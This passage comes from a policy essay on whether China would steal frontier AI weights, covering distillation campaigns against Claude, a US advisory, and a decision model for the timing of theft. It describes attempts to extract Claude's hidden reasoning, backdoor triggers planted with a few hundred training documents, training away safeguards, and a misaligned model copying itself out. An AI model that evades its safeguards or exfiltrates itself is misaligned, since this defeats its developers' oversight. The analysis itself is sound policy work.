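Of these accounts, only *AI 2027* shows China accepting detection in the strict sense, because it reports what China's planners expected beforehand. The sequel describes a theft so conspicuous that the planners probably expected the victim to notice, but it leaves out their reasoning. Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, assumes that China will steal what it needs, mostly in secret. The idea that China would knowingly accept detection therefore comes from one small group of forecasters, and the other writers neither adopt it nor argue against it.

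## What China had to gain in 2026: expert testimony and the copying already under way

The fictional Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* accept detection because they believe that faster AI research will decide the race. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes China's aims differently. Andrew Lohn leads a small team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On 30 April he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's motives for stealing AI had until recently been limited.

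### A limited motive that is growing

Lohn thinks the United States and China have different goals for AI. American companies are trying to build the most capable AI at any cost, hoping it will replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its models to reach as many users as possible. Its companies give away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many jobs, which takes customers from American companies and weakens American influence as a supplier. China doesn't need the very best model for this, and Lohn warned Americans not to assume that it shares their fixation on having one.

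China is also wary of depending on American technology. It blocks American AI services, and a week before the testimony the Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the AI chips Washington had recently cleared for export. Lohn suggested that the Communist Party may fear losing access in a crisis. The Party is probably also aware that a developer can hide a trigger in a model, so that a certain phrase or topic changes its behaviour, and that as few as 250 planted training documents can be enough to create one. Stolen weights could also contain such triggers.

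If Lohn is right, China's leaders are less likely to risk a crisis for one model than *AI 2027* assumes. But his is one expert's reading of Chinese policy, and the November article in *Qiushi* suggests that the leadership may be taking superintelligence more seriously. Distrust also hasn't kept Chinese military researchers away from American AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences who used the company's model, Claude, to build software for suppressing air defences. The user later changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

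Lohn thought the motive to steal was growing mainly because of AI's hacking ability. In 2025 an AI system from XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a bug-hunting leaderboard. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos Preview, which was even better at hacking, and withheld it from the public. Chinese researchers can study an ordinary American model by using it, but if they want to know what Mythos can do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it". He added that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which made the companies even more attractive targets.

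A thief has little reason to accept detection when stealing the backlog. A list of flaws is a small file that a hacker could copy without a conspicuous transfer, and it is worth most while the victim doesn't know it has leaked. A developer that noticed the theft would hurry to get the flaws fixed, although Lohn pointed out that fixes can take a long time to reach systems that are hard to restart. The weights of a model that finds flaws lose less value if the theft is detected, because the thief can keep using the model to find new ones.

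Lohn gave no probability that China would steal weights. He called its incentives "mixed", but he had no doubt that China was acquiring AI technology by recruiting and coercing researchers, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and training models on the output of American ones. He called the danger that AI would greatly strengthen Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized". By September there was more evidence of the danger, at least from Russia. Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, which means such a group loses less when a victim discovers its tools.

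Lohn mainly recommended specific federal security requirements for developers large enough to afford them, such as those with at least $500 million in revenue. He considered the state laws in California and New York too vague. If Congress did not act, he thought CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, might be able to impose requirements itself, as another agency already does for pipelines and railways. He also wanted the government to share more intelligence with AI companies and increase funding for the office that tracks smuggled chips. Above all, he wanted Congress to help developers with energy, finance or regulation only after they prove they can protect their technology.

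One of his more modest proposals was for CISA to make developers report breaches. This would matter a great deal in a smash-and-grab theft, because the government cannot respond to a theft it hasn't heard about.

### How distillation works

The copying of models that Lohn described is distillation, which leaves the original weights where they are. A developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to train another model, the student:

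1. The developer gets access to the teacher. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies go through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities.
2. It sends the teacher many prompts in the areas it wants to copy, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and filters out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers. If *x* is a prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer.
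5. It may also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

The reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic therefore hides Claude's raw reasoning, and Chinese companies put a lot of effort into making Claude write it out anyway. One of them tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

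A distilled model has its own weights and only approximates the original. Its developer also needs a good base model and the chips to train it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that such copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also doubted the copies' abilities would last as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

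Anthropic's experiments suggest that the gains from distillation are still large. Anthropic found that distillation could greatly improve a student with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, and that the student also improved at biology and hacking, even when the exchanges barely touched on them. Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But its finding is compatible with Kratsios's, since a student can improve a great deal and still be worse than its teacher.

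### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, to train Kimi K3.

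Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The general accusation is better supported because Anthropic had independently traced several of the campaigns.

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government had ordered or paid for the campaigns. Anthropic's findings suggest that the government was not supervising the campaigns closely. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved its answers for training. Those requests included surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, and working credentials for a Russian government database. An intelligence service in charge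 of the campaigns would be very unlikely to have let this material reach Anthropic.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop "leveling false allegations to smear China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had made much the same case in July, when American officials threatened sanctions after the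 release of Kimi K3 (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

The ministry thus denied the campaigns but defended distillation itself. Its legal argument has some force, because Lohn was unsure whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. If China copied weights from inside an American data centre, it could not use that argument and could only deny having done it.

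The accusation does not seem to have done much diplomatic damage. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the accusation came only weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi, where AI was expected to come up. Trump still announced an agreement with Xi on AI guardrails in November.

### Exposure did not stop the copying

Anthropic had first named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than six months before the advisory, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The three had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, gave the numbers as 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and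 June. The counts that Anthropic published in September were much higher:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3 million in 10 days of June |

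At its July rate, DeepSeek would have taken about four hours to reach the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the February totals have no stated time period. But DeepSeek and Moonshot continued after Anthropic exposed them. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable 5.

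Banning accounts did not work much better. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. MiniMax also adapted quickly when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of its campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Stronger safeguards had more effect in one case. Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards spoiled the results and Z.AI eventually gave up. It also targeted another American company's top model, so the safeguards protected Fable without ending the campaign.

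DeepSeek and Moonshot could hardly have expected to stay unnoticed after February. In that limited sense they accepted detection, although they still disguised their traffic. But they risked little. Resellers could replace the accounts they lost, and their government could deny the accusations it faced. In September the commerce ministry was still complaining about threatened sanctions. A state that raids a data centre risks its agents, its access and its relations with the United States, so the companies' persistence is weak evidence that the Chinese government would take that chance.

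A distiller also loses less than a weights thief when it is interrupted. Each exchange is useful for training as soon as the company has saved it. A campaign that Anthropic stops halfway has therefore still produced half the data, while half of a weights file is usually of very little use.

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 for help with AI research. Chinese companies already get some of that help. Alibaba used Claude to build infrastructure for developing its own models and to study new model architectures, and MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software. As long as these companies can rent a model through resellers, they have less need for its weights.

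### What is still worth stealing

Open-weight models roughly limit how much a state can gain by stealing a model that the public can already use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December the leading Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and an American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware, citing a Mozilla report, gave a slightly larger gap for Chinese models in its headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In April Lohn had put the usual gap at about half a year.

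These figures compare models that developers have released, and benchmark scores may miss differences that matter in long research projects. They still allow a rough estimate of how much time a theft would save. Suppose that a developer will release its model in *w* months, that Chinese companies will match it *g* months after that, and that a thief needs *s* months to get the stolen copy working well. The theft then saves

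*w* + *g* − *s* months.

For a model that is already public, *w* is zero. If the gap is three months and getting the copy running takes one, as in *AI 2027*, the theft saves two months. If the developer would have kept the model to itself for another six months, the theft saves eight months. The saving could be much larger for a model that the developer never releases, because competitors would have no direct access to it for distillation.

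By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. Distilling the public models can still help China match the Mythos models sooner, though it doesn't reveal what the Mythos models can do. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters account of the June letter in which Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner.

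Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, also concluded that unreleased models are the most valuable targets. His short post, which he says he wrote in little more than an hour, goes through the possible reasons for a theft and is sceptical about most of them:

| Possible reason | Banerjee's assessment |
|---|---|
| Selling public access to the model | Unprofitable, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs |
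| Learning how to build better models | Limited, because weights reveal the architecture but few of the methods |
| Misusing the model | Possible, because a thief can train away the safeguards |
| Selling the weights to other states | Perhaps worth over $100 million, but doubtful if open-weight models are close behind |
| Using a model before its release | Valuable if it speeds up AI research a lot, perhaps not otherwise |
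| Publishing the weights on principle | Unlikely for a state, because revealing the theft would be diplomatically costly |

He adds that a misaligned model could copy itself out. His example of a valuable target is an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. He thinks stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a country that is behind to leap ahead. As with Agent-2, that figure would overstate the gain for a country that already has good models.

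Banerjee recognises that developers might tighten security so much after a theft that attackers would have only one chance, although he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. He also explains that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model's weights, then test whether a publicly offered model was a stolen copy by seeing if it responded to the passphrase. A state that wants to hide a theft therefore has to keep the model from the public.

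The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, adds a use that Banerjee leaves out. China could steal an unreleased model and distil it into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, which makes theft more attractive to a country short of chips. With the weights on its own computers, it would need no false accounts, and nobody could hide the model's reasoning or cut off access. Success with distillation doesn't remove the motive for theft, because the same engineers could get more out of a better teacher model.

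### No publicly known theft of frontier weights

As of December 2026, no theft of frontier weights by a state appears to be publicly known. Lohn's testimony, the September advisory and Anthropic's accounts of distillation don't describe one. The Cipher Brief's two examples of security failures at leading developers are Linwei Ding's theft of AI code from Google and a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of AI designs. Neither involved the weights of a finished model. The main public claim that states have stolen weights still comes from anonymous insiders, who told Harris and Harris that it was happening regularly.

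Kratsios accused foreign entities of distillation, which works through a model's ordinary answers. News coverage can give a different impression because American officials describe distillation as theft. The Washington Examiner, for instance, wrote that the entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence against undetected thefts. It is somewhat better evidence against a detected one, since Anthropic and the American government were willing to name Chinese companies over a lesser offence. But a developer might be embarrassed to admit that its weights had been stolen, and the government might prefer to respond in secret.

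Criminals already carry out fast thefts without caring whether the victim finds out. Anthropic described hackers associated with ShinyHunters who used Claude to speed up their work. The group steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays, so its victims are bound to learn of the theft. The hackers took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and in another case they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Their victims' data was probably easier to steal than a frontier developer's weights, but a state could put far more skill and money into the same approach.

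## Steal now or wait: how stakes and timing drive the decision

A state that wants to steal an American model has to choose which one to take, when to act and whether to hide the theft. Published accounts differ in their assumptions about these choices, and several leave some of them open.

| Account | Model the thief takes | Assumed value | Moment | Chances | Does the thief expect detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
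| RAND | Any frontier model | Misuse, and savings on training | None in particular | Not discussed | Usually not |
| Aschenbrenner | One that can do an AI researcher's work | Wipes out the American lead | Just before an intelligence explosion | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-2 | Triples the pace of algorithmic research | February 2027 | Perhaps one | Yes |
| Harris and Harris | Weights, methods or both | Enough to finish superintelligence | When a laboratory gets noticeably close | Many, if their informants are right | Not stated |
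| Sequel to *AI 2027*, first theft | Agent-2 | As in *AI 2027* | January to April 2027 | More than one | Probably |
| Sequel, second theft | Agent-4 | Puts China ahead | About September 2027 | More than one | Not stated |
| Lohn | Mythos Preview or a similar model | Hacking ability | While its developer withholds it | Not discussed | Not discussed |

*AI 2027* is the only scenario that gives a figure for how much the stolen model would speed up research, and the only one in which the thieves compare possible dates for the theft.

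### A rule for choosing the moment

In that story, China's leaders must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. A short calculation illustrates what their choice depends on. It does not come from any of the accounts, and its inputs are round numbers, not estimates of what Chinese planners believe.

Net gain = *p* × (*m* − *h*) × *T* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *m* is the AI R&D progress multiplier that the stolen model would give the thief, and *h* is the multiplier the thief already gets from its own models. *T* is the number of months the stolen model stays useful, up to the point when the thief would have had an equally good model anyway. *C* is the harm to the thief from being exposed, including retaliation and lost agents.

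The result is in research-months, each equal to the algorithmic research the thief's developers would do in a month without AI. Planners would have to express *C* in the same unit by asking how much research they would give up to avoid the consequences.

Suppose the thief's own models give it a research multiplier of 1.25 and a stolen model stays useful for six months. Successfully stealing the early Agent-1, with its multiplier of 1.5, yields 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 research-months. Stealing Agent-2, with a multiplier of 3, yields 1.75 × 6 = 10.5. Agent-2's multiplier is only twice as high, but stealing it is worth seven times as much because the thief gains only the difference between the stolen model's multiplier and its own.

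If exposure would do the state the same harm now or later, waiting is the better choice when the later chance of success is more than one seventh of today's. For planners who put today's chance at 70 per cent, that means waiting is better as long as they expect the later chance to stay above 10 per cent. OpenBrain's security would have to improve dramatically for an early theft to be the better choice.

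The losses from exposure affect whether a state should steal at all. If those losses equal three research-months, stealing the early Agent-1 is a mistake even if success is certain, but stealing Agent-2 with a 70 per cent chance of success still yields a net gain of more than four research-months. A state could therefore hold back for years and then act suddenly, with no change in its character or its hacking skills.

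The rule assumes that the state has only one chance to steal a model. A state with two chances might steal both models, but the early theft would alert the victim. If that cut the later theft's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent, the state would lose an expected 2.1 research-months, more than it could ever gain from stealing Agent-1.

A better model is always coming, so a state will keep waiting unless something gives it a reason to act. In *AI 2027* the possible gain grows sevenfold in about a year, or by 60 per cent a quarter. Waiting another quarter then makes sense unless the chance of success drops by about 40 per cent in that time. Gradual security improvements rarely lower it that fast, but a change with a known deadline might, such as new contract requirements or a move to isolated networks. Anthropic plans to finish most of a list of security improvements by July 2027, which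 should make its weights safer after that date but gives an attacker a reason to act before it.

### Fast and open, or slow and hidden

The same rule can compare an open theft with a hidden one. Suppose staying hidden takes three of Agent-2's six useful months. The thief then loses 1.75 × 3 = 5.25 research-months by hiding. If both methods are certain to work and the hidden thief is never found out, open theft is better as long as exposure sets the thief back less than 5.25 research-months. If both methods have a 60 per cent chance of success, the threshold drops to 3.15.

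A state that hides its theft may still be found out later. If that happens half the time, hiding only halves the expected harm to the state from exposure. In this example, stealing openly is then the better choice whenever the harm from exposure is small enough for theft to be worth attempting at all.

Assuming that open and hidden thefts are equally likely to succeed favours the open thief. A tight upload limit can make a fast theft over the network impossible, while a slow one might still succeed. If an open theft of Agent-2 has a 40 per cent chance of success and a hidden one 80 per cent, both have an expected yield of 4.2 research-months. The hidden theft is then the better choice if exposure would do the thief any harm, unless it is just as likely to be detected.

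Other inputs change the answer too. In the table below, the thief's own models have a multiplier of 1.25 unless the row gives another figure. If an open theft and a hidden one are both certain to succeed, the last column is also the largest loss from exposure at which the open theft is better than the hidden one.

| Case | Multiplier from stolen model | Useful months | Gain from an open theft | Loss from hiding for three months |
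|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Agent-1 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Agent-2 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| Agent-2, thief's own multiplier is 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent-2, half the chips per researcher | 2.1 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Agent-2, a quarter of the chips | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Slow progress | 1.75 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very fast progress | 3 | 3 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

In the slow-progress case, the successor to Agent-1 has a multiplier of only 1.75, but either model stays useful for a year. Agent-1 is then worth three research-months and its successor six, so waiting is better only if the chance of stealing the successor later is more than half the chance of stealing Agent-1 now. The thief loses little by hiding the theft, because there is plenty of time left. Slow progress therefore favours an earlier and quieter theft than the one in *AI 2027*.

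Very fast progress has the opposite effect. If the stolen model is out of date after three months, a hidden theft that takes three months gains nothing, so the state must choose between stealing openly and not stealing. Better compression makes a hidden theft quicker. If the thief can copy the weights in six days, as might be possible under OpenBrain's loose limit, hiding sets the thief back by about a third of a research-month, which leaves hardly any reason to accept detection.

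The rows on chips use a simple model from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to estimate how much AI helps researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, treats labour and computing power for experiments as about equally important to algorithmic research. With computing power fixed, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so a multiplier of 3 requires nine times as much labour. If a thief can run only a quarter as many copies per researcher, and labour falls in proportion, the ninefold increase shrinks to 2.25 times and the multiplier to 1.5. Agent-2 would then speed up the thief's research no more than the early Agent-1 in the first row.

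That thief also has fewer chips for experiments, so it achieves less in each research-month. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks experiments could still become a serious bottleneck. He notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic despite limits on computing power. He adds that this doesn't rule out a bottleneck a little later. A country short of chips would probably reach it sooner.

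Another problem with testing ideas on small computers is that some improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. He thinks the effect on a leading company's research is small. It could be larger for a thief that cannot do the biggest runs, though China's leading developers already train very capable models and would be far less limited than that.

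### How much AI speeds up AI research

The multiplier matters more than any other input, and for most of 2026 outsiders could do little more than guess at it. The best evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

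METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this lower figure could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

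Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

METR measured overall progress, but the multiplier in *AI 2027*, *m*, covers only algorithmic research. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of progress, so the overall pace is (1 + *m*) / 2. The next table applies METR's 80 per cent to each of its estimates, converts the result into a multiplier and puts that into the decision rule. It again assumes six useful months and a home multiplier of 1.25.

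| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace due to AI alone | Research multiplier | Gain from a successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest method) | 1.08 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.3 research-months |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 7.1 research-months |
| 2.9 (highest method) | 2.52 | 4.0 | 16.7 research-months |

The main estimate puts Anthropic's internal models between late Agent-1 and Agent-2. Lifland and colleagues use a different comparison with the scenario and match the same evidence to April 2027, after OpenBrain has finished Agent-3. Cotra estimates a multiplier of roughly 2 to 3 for algorithmic research, which is closer to the table.

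Cotra's model implies that researchers are getting far more help than the overall pace suggests, because under its square-root rule a multiplier of 2 to 3 requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace as the easier improvements run out takes even more, perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, which is consistent with the model. Other estimates were much lower. On METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argued in July that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day implied an uplift of more than two. An uplift of two would give a multiplier of only 1.4.

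Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A thief would want those internal models, so public benchmarks may understate the value of the best target.

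*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that the writer nostalgebraist opened on the forum LessWrong in 2024, offers a good alternative explanation for at least part of the acceleration. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic showed no such change then, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had sped up the industry on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, and it is not.

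Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument. It found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, so the dispute is about what has kept the pace up since. Outsiders can't settle it while the evidence remains redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models are still better than before, but they would help a thief's research much less than the main estimate implies.

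Google DeepMind's account of its own research is also less dramatic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October finding is more specific, but it may already be out of date. AI may also speed up research much more at one company than at another, which would make a thief's choice of target important.

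### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November, reports the company's record of log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the risk of showing competitors the company's progress.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Two days later METR published an analysis of 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156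 a year since, about seven times as fast.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but much weaker evidence of why. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that ordinary causes could account for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Human ideas and delayed computing power could therefore have produced a sudden drop with little help from AI. Pachocki himself suggested that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which implies that he didn't think it had happened yet.

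Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model useful to a researcher. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Models with similar loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

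OpenAI's broader capability scores show no break like the one in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long output, so predicting each token better does not necessarily raise those scores at the same rate.

The record is therefore little evidence about *m*, but it is relevant to *T*. If base models improve much faster than before, whatever the cause, a stolen one goes out of date sooner. Under the decision rule, the state then loses more by spending months hiding.

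### Whether Chinese leaders see the same stakes

The rule measures everything in research-months, so it suits leaders who care most about the pace of AI research. Suppose such leaders estimate the damage from exposure at three research-months and their chance of success at 60 per cent. An open theft of Agent-2 would gain them a net 3.3 research-months. A hidden theft that took three months and was never detected would gain them 3.15, so they would narrowly prefer the open one.

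Leaders who valued research a third as much would put the same damage at nine research-months. The open theft would then be a net loss of 2.7 research-months, while the hidden theft would still be worthwhile. Two governments with the same hacking ability and the same target could therefore choose differently because one thinks AI research will decide the race and the other thinks it is one industry among several.

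Until the autumn, most of the public evidence suggested a leadership of the second kind. This evidence included Lohn's account of China's aims and the lack of any sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. If the leaders had secretly changed their minds, such evidence might not show it.

The best evidence of a shift is the November warning in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, about an intelligence explosion, the same process that makes Agent-2 worth stealing. But the article describes that process as a danger, and leaders who fear that AI could develop its own goals might hesitate to let thousands of copies of a stolen American model run their research, especially if they also suspect hidden triggers in the weights. Fear of losing control and fear of falling behind both raise the stakes, but only fear of falling behind gives leaders a reason to steal.

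The reception of *AI 2027* in China offers a little more evidence, though it dates from April 2025. Within a day of the scenario's publication, an article about it appeared on WeChat, the financial portal Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. The article's timeline left out everything about China, including the theft. A video site carried part of an interview with two of the scenario's writers, but the excerpt ended before they discussed the race with China. The scenario's website remained accessible in China without special software.

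Ordinary readers were more direct. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views in three days. Many contributors objected to how the scenario portrayed China, some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction, and others suspected it was an attempt to influence American policy. One blogger who did retell the theft called the scenario a science fiction article, and the post had 24 readers two weeks later.

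The cuts were probably self-censorship by cautious writers and editors. If the leadership had already regarded superintelligence as a central security question, one might expect tighter control of foreign forecasts about it and a consistent official line. The absence of both suggests that the leadership did not see it that way, but censors also tend to ignore material with few readers, and officials' views may have changed since the spring of 2025.

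Chinese officials have had much more evidence since then. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Chinese officials can read both documents without spies, but spies inside Anthropic could still obtain the redacted evidence, from which planners could learn whether the model is worth a great deal or almost nothing to them. A state undecided about an open theft therefore has a reason to protect its covert access a little longer.

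## What being caught would cost, and whether the stolen model could be used

Stealing a model openly makes sense only if the state can withstand the response, and the published scenarios give less support for this assumption than for any other. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders go ahead with the theft even though they expect OpenBrain to notice it. The consequences turn out to be mild, but *AI 2027* never explains why the leaders could count on that.

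### Spies and access

The most certain consequence is the investigation. By May 2027 in AI 2027, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people with suspect political views, and its American rivals adopt some of the same measures. China, which had "legions" of spies at OpenBrain in January, is left with one.

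Besides copying secrets, those spies told Beijing how far the Americans had got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state with a poor view of its rival may miss the approach of superintelligence, or may mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough and attack. Counting chips and data centres isn't enough, because better algorithms can matter as much, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If China lost its spies by using them for one theft, it would have to judge American progress mostly from outside, just when a misjudgement would be most dangerous.

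Tighter security also harms the victim. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that research slows down when fewer employees can reach the weights or know about each other's work. He considers clearances for everyone unworkable, because many essential people at American AI companies are not citizens. If a detected theft pushed a developer into such measures anyway, the delay would partly compensate China for losing its spies. The dismissals do OpenBrain little harm because AI already does much of its research, but a real developer in December 2026 would probably lose more.

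### Sanctions and chips

The United States already restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, so it has less left to withhold in response to a theft. Threatening to withdraw the chips it still permits would do little to deter China, because China had still not bought them in April and, according to Lohn, was accepting shortages to promote its own chip industry.

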